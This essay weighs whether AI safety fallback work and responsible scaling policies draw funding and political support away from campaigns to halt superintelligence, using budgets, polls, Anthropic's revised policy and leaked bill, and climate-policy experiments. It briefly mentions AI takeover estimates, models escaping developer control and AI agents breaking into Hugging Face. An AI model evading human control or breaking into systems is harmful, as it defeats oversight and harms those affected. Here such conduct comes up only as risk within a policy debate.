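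ControlAI's staff is easier to count than its money. If none of its 15 or so employees earned more than $200,000, its payroll was at most about $3 million, and it also spent money on advertising. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour ask for far more than the group has now. PauseAI said in mid-2026 that its money would run out in October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. A complete count of the halt side would also include the Future of Life Institute's campaigning, but the funding gap between halt campaigns and fallback work is so wide that this would hardly change the comparison.

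The campaigns are so small that even a slight diversion would matter to them. One per cent of the 2025 grants would be about $5.5 million, which is most of MIRI's yearly spending and about nine times what PauseAI had received in total.

### Tegmark's two camps and the reply

In October 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, published a post called "Which side of the AI safety community are you in?" He put people who want to "race to superintelligence safely" in Camp A. They typically argue that capitalism, China or something else makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. People in Camp B oppose the race because they expect it to end in extinction, tyranny or loss of control.

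This division has no obvious place for a researcher who would welcome a halt but works on safeguards in case one never happens. In *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a researcher who was leaving technical work to campaign for a halt called Tegmark's framing counterproductive and proposed another. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go as well as possible if the race continues. Under this framing, someone can work on one plan and be glad that others work on the other.

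The writer of the reply thought Plan 2 received so much more funding that extra money would do more good in Plan 1, even by the standards of people who had more hope in Plan 2. This is an argument from neglectedness, which holds that extra effort usually achieves most where few people have yet done the obvious things. A commenter added that neglectedness should count for more than a person's confidence in either plan. Even if a race looked almost hopeless, a small effort at safety would be worth adding if nobody was making one. The same argument could favour fallback work if halt campaigns had most of the money.

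The writer was less sure why the imbalance existed, but suggested that Coefficient (then still widely known as Open Philanthropy) might oppose Plan 1, or that its staff might be uncomfortable supporting something so far outside ordinary politics.

The reply also gave a social explanation for why researchers are reluctant to endorse a halt. It said that some people in the field want status and persuade themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will be the most careful. Sincere researchers on Plan 2 often share workplaces and friends with these people and gradually pick up their reluctance. The writer feared that asking people to pick a side would push the sincere researchers further towards that group.

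The evidence for this is mostly personal impression. One commenter listed bad reasons people might be drawn to Plan 2, including money, a wish to feel in control and fear of looking weird in front of friends. But the same commenter had also spoken to people who understood the whole argument for pessimism and sincerely disagreed with it. Some thought a long pause could become unstable, or that governments would agree to one only after much scarier demonstrations of AI's abilities. Miotti and colleagues similarly say that many researchers at AI companies worry about extinction in private but never mention it in public. Neither account distinguishes people who keep quiet to fit in from people who doubt that a halt would work.

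If conformity does play a part, the campaigns mainly lose signatures. Signing a statement takes a minute, so a shortage of staff cannot explain why a researcher who favours a halt has not signed.

### Total effort and the next $10 million

The case for a donation depends on the extra good it would do, which usually shrinks as a field grows because donors fund the best projects first. People sometimes reject the argument from neglectedness because they think fallback work has achieved more than halt campaigns ever will. Even if they are right, that comparison can be a poor guide to where the next donation should go.

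Suppose, purely for illustration, that the benefit of each kind of work grows with the square root of its budget, so that four times the money does twice as much good. Suppose also that fallback work gets $400 million a year and halt campaigns get $10 million. If fallback work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points times the square root of its budget in millions, and halt campaigns lower it by 0.3 points times the square root of theirs, then fallback work is twice as effective at equal budgets. The results under these assumptions are as follows.

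| | Fallback work | Halt campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Present budget | $400 million | $10 million |
| Risk reduction from the present budget | 12 points | 0.95 points |
| Further reduction from another $10 million | 0.15 points | 0.39 points |

Fallback work achieves over twelve times as much in total, but the next $10 million would do more than twice as much good in a halt campaign. Under this rule, the campaign remains the better use of that money as long as halt work is at least about a fifth as effective as fallback work at equal budgets. Moving $10 million from fallback work to the campaign would also lower risk by a net 0.24 points, since the lost fallback work would add 0.15 points and the extra campaigning would remove 0.39.

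The example stops working if a campaign achieves almost nothing until it reaches a certain size. Miotti and colleagues think ControlAI needs about $50 million a year, with a wide margin of error, for a roughly 10% chance of winning an international ban within a few years. If they are right about the threshold, $10 million given alone might have almost no effect. They expect diminishing returns above the threshold. They estimate a chance of about 30% with $500 million a year, so the first $50 million adds ten percentage points and each further $50 million adds an average of about two.

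Miotti and colleagues acknowledged that these probabilities came mostly from gut feeling. When the plan appeared on the forum LessWrong under the title *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader called the estimate an enormous exaggeration and another complained that no reasoning supported 30% over 3% or 0.3%. ControlAI replied that two of the three authors had separately guessed similar numbers, and it then changed the title. Their agreement is weak evidence for the numbers, because two colleagues who share a theory of how campaigns work are likely to make similar guesses.

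Another reader asked a more useful question, which was whether the third, fourth and fifth people hired to brief the US Congress would get as many meetings as the first. ControlAI expected them to do at least as well, because they would inherit a tested briefing and a list of politicians who had already signed up. This is plausible for a small group that has met only a few of the people it wants to reach, but it cannot continue indefinitely because Congress has only 535 voting members.

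A strong case for giving the next dollar to a halt campaign is not evidence that fallback work drew money away from the campaign. A field can be short of funds simply because few donors ever believed in it.

### Whether the people would have moved

An engineer who studies deception in language models has spent years learning skills of little use in a legislator's office. If her project closed, she might find another research job, leave the field or join a team that makes AI more capable.

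The campaigns' own accounts suggest that they don't depend on recruiting such people. Miotti and colleagues report that a single employee in Canada, with no previous policy experience, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. In Britain, roughly three advocates each signed up about 31 lawmakers a year. lgonza and a co-writer compared this rate with those of eight other British campaigns and found it among the most efficient. Both writers belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and a signature is only an early step towards a law. Still, junior staff achieved these results through cold calls. PauseAI says that about 200 people apply to volunteer each month, more than it can take in, and that it lacks the money to organise them.

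If a beginner can learn to brief politicians in a few months, the charge that safety research deprives campaigns of talent is weaker. Many safety researchers could then learn to do it too, which weakens the common excuse that they lack the skills. But any diversion of money is more serious, since a modest salary can apparently pay for a good deal of lobbying.

Halt campaigns and fallback work probably compete most for two groups of people. The first is researchers who understand chips and AI training. MIRI's governance team needs them, and safety groups want some of the same people. The second is newcomers, who have not yet specialised. EA Crux Project describes the field's training pipeline as over-optimised for researchers, which would steer some potential organisers towards technical work before they had considered anything else. By its figures, though, the non-technical workforce has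 grown by about 30% a year since 2020, compared with 21% for the technical workforce.

Some people have moved into campaigning for a halt in mid-career. The Plan 1 reply came from someone who had spent three and a half years on alignment research, the study of how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Maxime Fournes, who now runs PauseAI, worked in deep learning for about ten years, then spent two years on the campaign full-time and unpaid.

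MIRI is the best-documented case. From 2000 until about 2022, it mainly did technical research on how to build superintelligence without catastrophe. One employee said a large research push in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing, but still thought it had been the right bet. MIRI announced a new strategy and new teams in 2024 (MIRI 2024), and by 2025 it was putting most of its effort into warning the public and designing a halt. Its yearly spending stayed between $5.4 million and $7.7 million from 2019 to 2024.

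So an entire research organisation can become a halt campaign without shrinking. But MIRI changed course because its leaders lost hope of solving the problem in time. Nobody had to close its research programme to free them for campaigning. Its example suggests that pessimists will switch to campaigning when research disappoints them, but it is little evidence of what the hundreds of researchers who expect safeguards to help would do.

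### Whether the money would have moved

Some donors kept supporting MIRI after this change. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million in its first fundraiser since 2019, with 62% of that coming from returning donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money, which brought the total to 57% of the $6 million target. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million.

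Moskovitz's $10 million gift is the clearest sign that the same donors can fund both kinds of work, because the fortune behind the largest funder of AI safety now also supports one of the best-known advocates of a halt. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* had already listed Open Philanthropy among donors of at least $500,000. But nobody has shown that the $10 million would otherwise have paid for safeguards. It may have been extra money, in which case the gift took no funding from fallback work, and fallback work had not been keeping that money from halt campaigns.

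Other funders seem less likely to shift money from fallback work to halt campaigns. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research and supports about a dozen causes, so a dollar it withheld from safeguards might go to another cause instead. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it seems unlikely to fund a campaign to stop OpenAI's main project. Tax law is another obstacle, since gifts to ControlAI are not tax-deductible and American charities are barred from funding some kinds of election work.

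Fallback research and halt campaigns are more likely to compete for money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its funder, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, wants speed limits and off-switches for AI as well as technical controls, so a research grant there could plausibly compete with a campaign. But the fund expected to give only about $30 million in 2026, less than 2% of the bulletin's total. The pool of money the two sides compete for may therefore be far smaller than the headline figures, even if Moskovitz's personal giving makes it larger than this one fund.

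The total amount of money is not fixed either. The Next Web reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI had gone public. Anthropic did so in November 2026. With that much new money, donors could expand halt campaigns many times over without cutting any safety research. They may not want to, because many of the new fortunes come from the companies that a halt would stop. Some people in grantmaking also say that the field lacks staff to find and check good projects. If so, fallback work might compete with campaigns for grantmakers' time even when there is plenty of money.

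Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups were still very underfunded in late November and that new money would help most if it came within weeks. Gates founded one such group, and most of the groups wrote their own descriptions in the post, so its praise for them warrants some caution, but the groups' budgets are consistent with the claim that they are underfunded.

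### Working on one and supporting the other

People, including safety researchers, can do much of what campaigns need without leaving their jobs. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, points out that most people cannot switch to working on AI full-time but can still add to public pressure. ControlAI says about 30,000 people have used its tools to send more than 200,000 messages to lawmakers, and about 2,000 supporters have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small actions.

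Organisations can also do both kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety, which does technical research, promised to give lawmakers in Washington and Brussels the signatures on Team Human's call for a global slowdown. An organisation has to divide its staff's time between such tasks, but collecting signatures takes few resources away from research.

No study measures how many people or dollars would have gone to halt campaigns without fallback work. The moves described above are too few, and depend too much on personal conviction, to support an estimate. PauseAI lists "crowding out" among the ways it might itself do harm, meaning that it could absorb money that would do more good elsewhere, and says this is hard to observe directly. Researchers could begin by asking grantmakers which projects they would have funded next, and by tracking what staff and donors do after a safety programme closes.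 The budgets give donors a good reason to consider halt campaigns for their next gift, but they do not show that much of the money for fallback work would go to those campaigns if the work ended.

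## Whether fallback plans weaken the political case for a halt

Fallback plans could also hurt a halt campaign by making politicians less willing to stop the race. The plans might reassure politicians, make disagreement visible, or serve as a substitute for a halt, and each possibility would need different evidence.

Fallback plans could weaken support for a halt by reassuring people. A minister who learns that serious researchers have a plan for getting through an AI race, for example, might conclude that the danger is manageable. To show that this happens, a study would have to find that people who had heard about such a plan worried less, or supported a halt less, than similar people who had not.

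The concern about visible disagreement is that politicians who see some experts asking for a halt and others asking for better safeguards will feel free to ignore them all. Supporting this would take evidence that legislators who heard divided testimony did less than those who heard a united message, and that fallback plans caused the division. A researcher who doubts that a halt would work will doubt it whether or not she publishes a plan.

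Substitution occurs when officials under pressure to act adopt a weaker measure and treat the problem as dealt with. It is the hardest of the three to prove, because one must show that the stronger measure had a real chance of being adopted, that the weaker one took support from it, and that the weaker one did not lead to something stronger later.

Proposing a weaker law can make a stronger one less likely to pass and still leave the world safer. Suppose the strong law would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points and the weak one by two. If the strong law has a 10% chance of passing, it reduces the risk by one point on average. If proposing the weak law lowers that chance to 5%, but the weak law has a 55% chance of passing, the average reduction rises to 1.6 points. But if the strong law had a 40% chance, and proposing the weak law lowered it to 10% and gave the weak law a 60%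 chance, the average reduction would fall from 4 points to 2.2. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who disagree about what is politically possible also disagree about compromise.

Politicians who publicly reject a halt mostly give reasons unrelated to fallback plans. Senator Ernst talked about China, and President Trump talked about globalism. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, but anyone who thinks the plans are a major obstacle has to explain why opponents of a halt rarely mention them.

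### How planning can affect the planner

The clearest testimony about whether fallback plans reassure people comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who wrote one. In 2023 he gave a talk at an effective altruism conference on how a company might align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon. In a preface to the published transcript, he wrote that his attitude to the risks now seemed to him "way too blasé". He thought there was something like a 10 to 20% chance of AI takeover if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years, and he admitted that he had lost sight of how terrible that was.

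He gave several causes. His own estimate had once been far higher, so 10 to 20% felt low. He often argued with people more pessimistic than he was, and had slipped into defending the plan's chances. He also saw his job as making the best of whatever situation developers were in, and keeping them out of it as somebody else's job.

This is one man's account of himself, though it is more believable because it is embarrassing. It shows that a planner can get used to a risk he considers unacceptable, and he gave the talk to an audience before he noticed. We don't know whether anyone in that audience became less worried. He changed his mind mainly because of two other people doing fallback work: Ryan Greenblatt, who worked with him on a fuller version of the plan, and Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards that his plan would probably not have met.

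Shlegeris kept the plan because he thought something even riskier was likely to happen without it. But he wrote that it was "not the plan that humanity deserves" and that it only made sense in dire circumstances. Any author can easily add a warning like this. Hobbhahn's plan isn't reassuring either, since under it catastrophe is the default outcome unless developers meet both of its goals. But a minister is much more likely to hear that a plan exists than to read it, and so may never see these warnings.

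### Asking for less than one wants

On 24 October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, which accused safety researchers of misleading the public about a halt. Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture, and Alfour later helped write ControlAI's $50 million plan.

They argued that many people in AI safety privately believed a saner world would already have stopped progress towards human-level AI. These people kept quiet because they thought a stop was infeasible, and feared that asking for one would damage their credibility on the measures they could get. They loudly endorsed milder policies instead, so politicians and investors inferred that most experts saw an acceptable way to continue. Anyone who asked for a stop then looked like a crank, which made asking riskier and kept more people quiet.

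In support of this, Leahy and Gabe reported being told many times that theirs was a minority view among safety researchers. They thought the remedy was for people at AI companies, safety nonprofits and Open Philanthropy to state plainly that progress should stop and that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying if it did not.

Much of the reply was about the word "lying". One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that someone can prefer a $20 minimum wage and honestly campaign for $15, provided they don't hide the preference. Gabe found this kind of response disappointing and answered it in *On Lies and Liars*. This dispute matters little for politics, because silence could make it harder for others to speak whether or not it counts as a lie. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant called OliviaJ made roughly this distinction. She agreed that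 people who hold back make honesty harder for others, but thought the language of lying and cowardice was off. She had also grown more sympathetic to people working with government since moving to Washington.

Another commenter asked whether most staff at Open Philanthropy and on the companies' safety teams believed the statement they were supposed to make. If they did not, their silence reflected ordinary disagreement, and demanding a confession would only produce accusations of secret dishonesty. A third commenter, an expert in animal advocacy, doubted that any social movement had achieved much by refusing to compromise.

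Leahy and Gabe's main example was Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, whom their essay called "the loudest silence". But on the same day, Christiano published his view that a global, lasting and enforced pause could reduce risk significantly if the world were united behind it. He added that the world was not united, that such a pause would have other significant drawbacks, and that a pause by the West alone would have more ambiguous effects. Holden Karnofsky wrote that month that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. He worried that his lack of active campaigning might be mistaken for opposition, which is close to what Leahy and Gabe were complaining about.

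These statements suggest that the harm comes from silence about a halt, and that researchers can write fallback plans while still speaking up for one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes plans for both a race and a deal, called for a pause on AI research and development "as soon as possible" in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). But politicians who have heard about the milder proposal may never see a careful statement on a forum, so such candour only partly answers the complaint.

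Candour also leaves disagreement visible, and may make it more obvious. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a forum post prompted by MIRI's change of strategy in 2024, argues that people who publicly call each other wrong largely cancel out each other's messages and give everyone else an excuse to ignore them. A reply disputed part of this, arguing that a split over the size of the risk need not become a split over policy. Someone can think the risk very high and still expect governments to make things worse, or think it moderate and still want governments to end the race. The post suggested that both sides might settle on working hard on alignment while slowing progress as much as possible. Experts who wanted to look more united than that would have to conceal what they think, which Leahy and Gabe would object to most of all.

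### Responsible scaling policies

The milder policy Leahy and Gabe had in mind was the responsible scaling policy, or RSP. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. It sorted models by how dangerous their abilities were and set protections for each level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

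Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended these policies in 2023 as a practical route to a pause. Companies would write down in advance what would make them stop, and governments would turn those conditions into law. Karnofsky similarly argued that few people would support an immediate pause, but that even people who thought the risks distant or small might agree that certain discoveries would justify one. He thought there was only a fairly small danger that governments would treat company policies as sufficient. He expected officials to treat the industry's rules as a minimum if there was strong political support for regulation, and thought the policies would be better than nothing if there wasn't.

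Critics expected fallback plans to displace stronger measures. Leahy and Gabe said that Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, had described its own version of such a policy as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. A reader of Karnofsky's 2023 post worried that the British government was looking for something to show voters, and that a weak industry scheme would take up political attention that safety advocates could have directed to a stronger one. The same reader complained that Anthropic's policy left it unclear what a pause would look like or how it would end.

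Anthropic (2026) dropped the commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company did so because it saw no point in stopping while everyone else raced ahead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic kept revising the policy and had reached version 3.3 by May.

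Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, argued for the change. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that a voluntary pause without regulation behind it had never been a core goal. He had earlier suggested in writing that such commitments include escape clauses for companies whose rivals ignored them. But a critic commenting on the post said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky could not recall encountering such claims and asked who had promised what. If the critic's account is right, the policy reassured people close to the company with a promise that the company could rewrite at any time. The critic's account is better evidence of reassurance than anything known about ministers.

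In the same discussion, a reader who had disagreed with the critic in 2023 conceded that the critic's view of these policies had "aged better than mine". Hubinger said that his argument had always depended on the policies becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely, and that the new version relied on transparency instead. Political will for slowing AI down had fallen well short of Karnofsky's hopes, but he thought this counted even more heavily against movements for an immediate pause, for which he had seen roughly no appetite.

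Part of Karnofsky's prediction came true. GovAI says that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, including publishing risk assessments and reporting incidents. The bill would also fine companies that broke the commitments in their own frameworks. But such a law is only as strict as the framework a company chooses to write, and Anthropic has since removed the pause commitment from its own.

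So company policies did become a minimum standard for regulation, but that standard mostly required disclosure. It is harder to say whether the policies also displaced a halt. Amodei apparently used them to argue against a moratorium, and they came from independent researchers as well as a company, which makes them the closest precedent for what critics fear from fallback plans. But if Karnofsky is right that there was little appetite for a halt, the policies can't have displaced much support for one. His critic replied that developers partly shape political will and could tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

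Amodei has since moved some way toward slowing AI development, but not to a halt. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In November, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and promised that Anthropic would not use each frontier-advancing model to improve later ones for 14 days after training it. Lifland's group estimated that such a wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout AI's takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The promise did not satisfy Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop. He had compared the slowdown proposed in Amodei's first essay to braking from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in Häggström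 (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already introduced a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to check AI companies for catastrophic risk.

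Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic's version would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence, and the companies they checked could pay them.

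In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim compared Anthropic's draft bill with FRONTIER. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would not have to consider the harm of failing to block it. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft had better provisions than FRONTIER on security, escaped models and automated AI research, but he feared that it would use up a rare political opportunity and prevent stronger rules.

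Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company's draft bill put ideas it had promoted for months into legal language, at the request of a few congressional offices, and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing any bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. He promised to revise the section on state powers. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds that people treat a draft bill as a request, so lawmakers learn from even a provisional draft what its sponsor would settle for.

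The leak shows an attempt at a compromise that might have undercut a stronger bill, but not that the attempt succeeded. Within four days of publication, critics had got Anthropic to promise a rewrite. Amodei's November principles also went further than the draft. As Lifland quotes them, they call for testing by government agencies or government-licensed organisations, and for power to block internal training as well as public release. The criticism may have contributed to this change, although Cimino had already said that the company was still working out how to turn Amodei's ideas on pacing into policy. Neither bill would impose a halt, so the episode concerns competition between two moderate measures.

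The case is also imperfect evidence about people like Hobbhahn. Anthropic sells the product that the bill would regulate, and Hashim attributed the draft's weaknesses to its business interests. The company can give legislators finished legal text that would cancel some state laws outright, whereas an independent researcher's plan for a race has no legal effect, and its author usually gains little if Congress picks the weaker option. The case is still relevant to independent plans because companies can borrow from them, as Amodei did with the idea of a middle ground. Researchers who want to avoid this could state in the plan itself which stronger measures they would prefer.

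California's record suggests that a milder law need not end demand for a stronger one. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Later California laws left that requirement out, but they came after the veto and so did not cause it. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Representative Ted Lieu was again calling for a "kill switch" in federal law in 2026. Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that each new state law strengthens safety advocates in federal negotiations, which helps explain why they were so angry about a draft that would override such laws. A modest law can be a step towards a stricter one if it leaves room for later additions, and Anthropic's draft would have left very little room.

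### Whether calls for a pause backfire

Supporters of moderate measures argue in turn that campaigns for a halt damage work that might otherwise succeed. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that campaigners should judge a pause by the version governments would actually adopt. She expected that version to leave out some major countries and not to cover hardware. At the rate of improvement she cited, chips would deliver 16 times as much performance for the same price after ten years, so AI capabilities could jump dangerously when the pause ended. She also expected the least cautious researchers to go to work for companies in countries that had not paused, some of them remotely. Safety research would need official approval, and the question of when to resume would become a culture war. Belrose also thought that safety researchers learn by testing methods on real models, and that a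 pause would leave them with nothing stronger than GPT-4.

That last point has lost most of its force, because a halt at the end of 2026 would leave researchers with far more capable models to study. The MIRI draft also addresses some of the other points, since it restricts chip research and cannot start without China. But Belrose's central point was that campaigners cannot control what governments do with their demand. Someone who campaigns for the MIRI draft could end up with a badly enforced national pause. Karnofsky gave the same warning in 2023, fearing that after a weak pause people would feel that its advocates had "cried wolf".

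More recent arguments support even an imperfect pause. The critic who debated Karnofsky in 2026 did not think a short pause in the past few years would have been useful in itself, but would have supported one to make later pauses much more likely. Lifland wants a pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China still insisted on racing after hard negotiation, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Nobody has tested whether rivals would exploit a pause, as Belrose expected, or negotiate, as Lifland hopes.

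Backlash could also happen without a pause, if an extreme demand makes politicians stop listening to everyone who worries about AI. The researchers whom Leahy and Gabe criticised gave this as their reason for keeping quiet, and Karnofsky said in 2026 that he feared "overreaching" could do harm. The donor who told MacAskill that AI safety just meant stopping AI is only one example. Karnofsky also described a lack of appetite for a pause, but that is not the same as backlash, because a campaign can fail to persuade legislators without making them reject milder laws.

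In September 2026, a researcher resigning from Anthropic warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that this and other warnings got some lawmakers' attention, while Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a safety bill. A warning that AI may kill everyone is not a demand for a halt, and lawmakers had also just seen AI agents break into Hugging Face. Still, Congress was discussing several moderate bills during those months, which suggests that alarming talk does not reliably drive politicians away from such measures.

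## What experiments on climate policy and protest show

Climate researchers have for years studied a similar worry, that hearing about other remedies for climate change makes voters less willing to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which is costly and politically difficult. These remedies range from nudging households towards green electricity to reflecting sunlight back into space. If the worry is right, proposing them could do more harm than good. Researchers can test it by telling a randomly chosen group about one of the remedies and comparing the group's support for emissions cuts with that of people who weren't told.

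In an equivalent AI experiment, researchers would tell one group about a fallback plan and then ask everyone whether they support a halt. None of the recent AI studies described here did that, so the climate experiments remain the best evidence on crowding out. The AI studies do provide evidence on how people choose between strong and weak rules, and on whether one warning about AI draws attention away from another.

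### Choosing between AI policies

In June 2026 pollsters asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63% preferred a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, while 17% preferred no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory guardrails, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the guardrails. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules to 38% when it was data centres with guardrails.

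The ban kept only a third of its 63% support once a milder option appeared. That may alarm halt campaigners, but it doesn't show that respondents changed their minds about the ban. They had to pick one policy from each pair, so someone who liked both the ban and the guardrails, but liked the guardrails slightly more, counted as a supporter of the ban in one question and not in the other.

The question's wording also favoured the guardrails option, which required models to have guardrails against extreme risks, including "evading human control" (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). This wording implied that companies can build such guardrails, which MIRI doubts and Hobbhahn's plan does not guarantee.

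In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. So at least 48% of the sample preferred guardrails to a ban but also accepted a condition that would amount to a ban for as long as companies could not meet it. A Future of Life Institute (2025) survey let people support more than one policy. Nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until safety is proven. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them backed both policies.

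*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents judged policy packages whose features varied at random. Respondents generally preferred safety to innovation, public rules to self-regulation by companies, and international to national approaches. These preferences should help a halt campaign, but the experiment did not test whether a weaker policy draws support away from a stronger one.

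### Whether one AI warning distracts from another

The largest experiments on competing AI messages tested a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

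The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

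*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* advises readers to assume that claims about one worry distracting from another are usually false. That may be right about worries, but a fallback plan is a remedy, and hearing about a remedy gives people a new reason to worry less. Hoes and Gilardi's result is therefore evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of concern, but not against the idea that a plan might reassure them.

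Campaigners have also tested how to talk about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of audience members at a Harvard event that included a talk by a halt advocate. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, and people who knew less about the subject shifted more. The study had no comparison group, and the 89 people whose before and after answers the researchers could match had chosen to attend.

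Work with broader audiences suggests opening with more familiar harms instead. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people avoid reminders of death and struggle with risks they cannot connect to their own lives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on small focus groups, recommends starting with jobs and harm to children, then discussing the Hugging Face break-in, and leaving catastrophe until last. This order is meant for promoting guardrails, and the focus groups did not compare it with a case for a halt.

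### A painless alternative to a carbon tax

The strongest evidence for crowding out comes from six experiments that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published in 2019. The main remedy in the experiments was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The alternative was a nudge, a policy that steers people without restricting their choices. This nudge would have electricity companies put households on a green energy plan unless they opted out.

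Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Unlike the AI poll, this design let people choose the stronger policy, the tax, together with the weaker nudge, so any lower support for the tax in the second group meant that fewer people wanted it even alongside the nudge.

| Experiment | Support for the tax when it was the only option | Support when a nudge was also available |
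|---|---|---|
| First test, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat, 401 people | 72% | 63% |
| Same nudge, with the tax's costs stressed, 399 people | 46% | 38% |
| Further test with the costs stressed, 402 people | 45% | 26% |
| Nudge about retirement savings instead, 400 people | 44% | 44% |

The falls in the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the pattern across the experiments is fairly clear. The retirement nudge made no difference, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect ran in only one direction, since considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

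Expertise did little to stop the nudge from reducing support for the carbon tax. The researchers surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Of those who considered the carbon tax first, 76% supported the tax, compared with 59% of those who considered the nudge first. This result matters more to critics of fallback plans than any from the general public, although the graduates were still making hypothetical decisions, with no party, donor or voter to please.

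The last experiment tested ways to prevent the effect. Asking about the nudge first lowered support for the tax from 70% to 60%, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers also explained that the nudge would achieve little, because most emissions come from other sources, support for the tax was 72%. Support for the nudge was 79% with this explanation and 82% without it. Explaining that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well.

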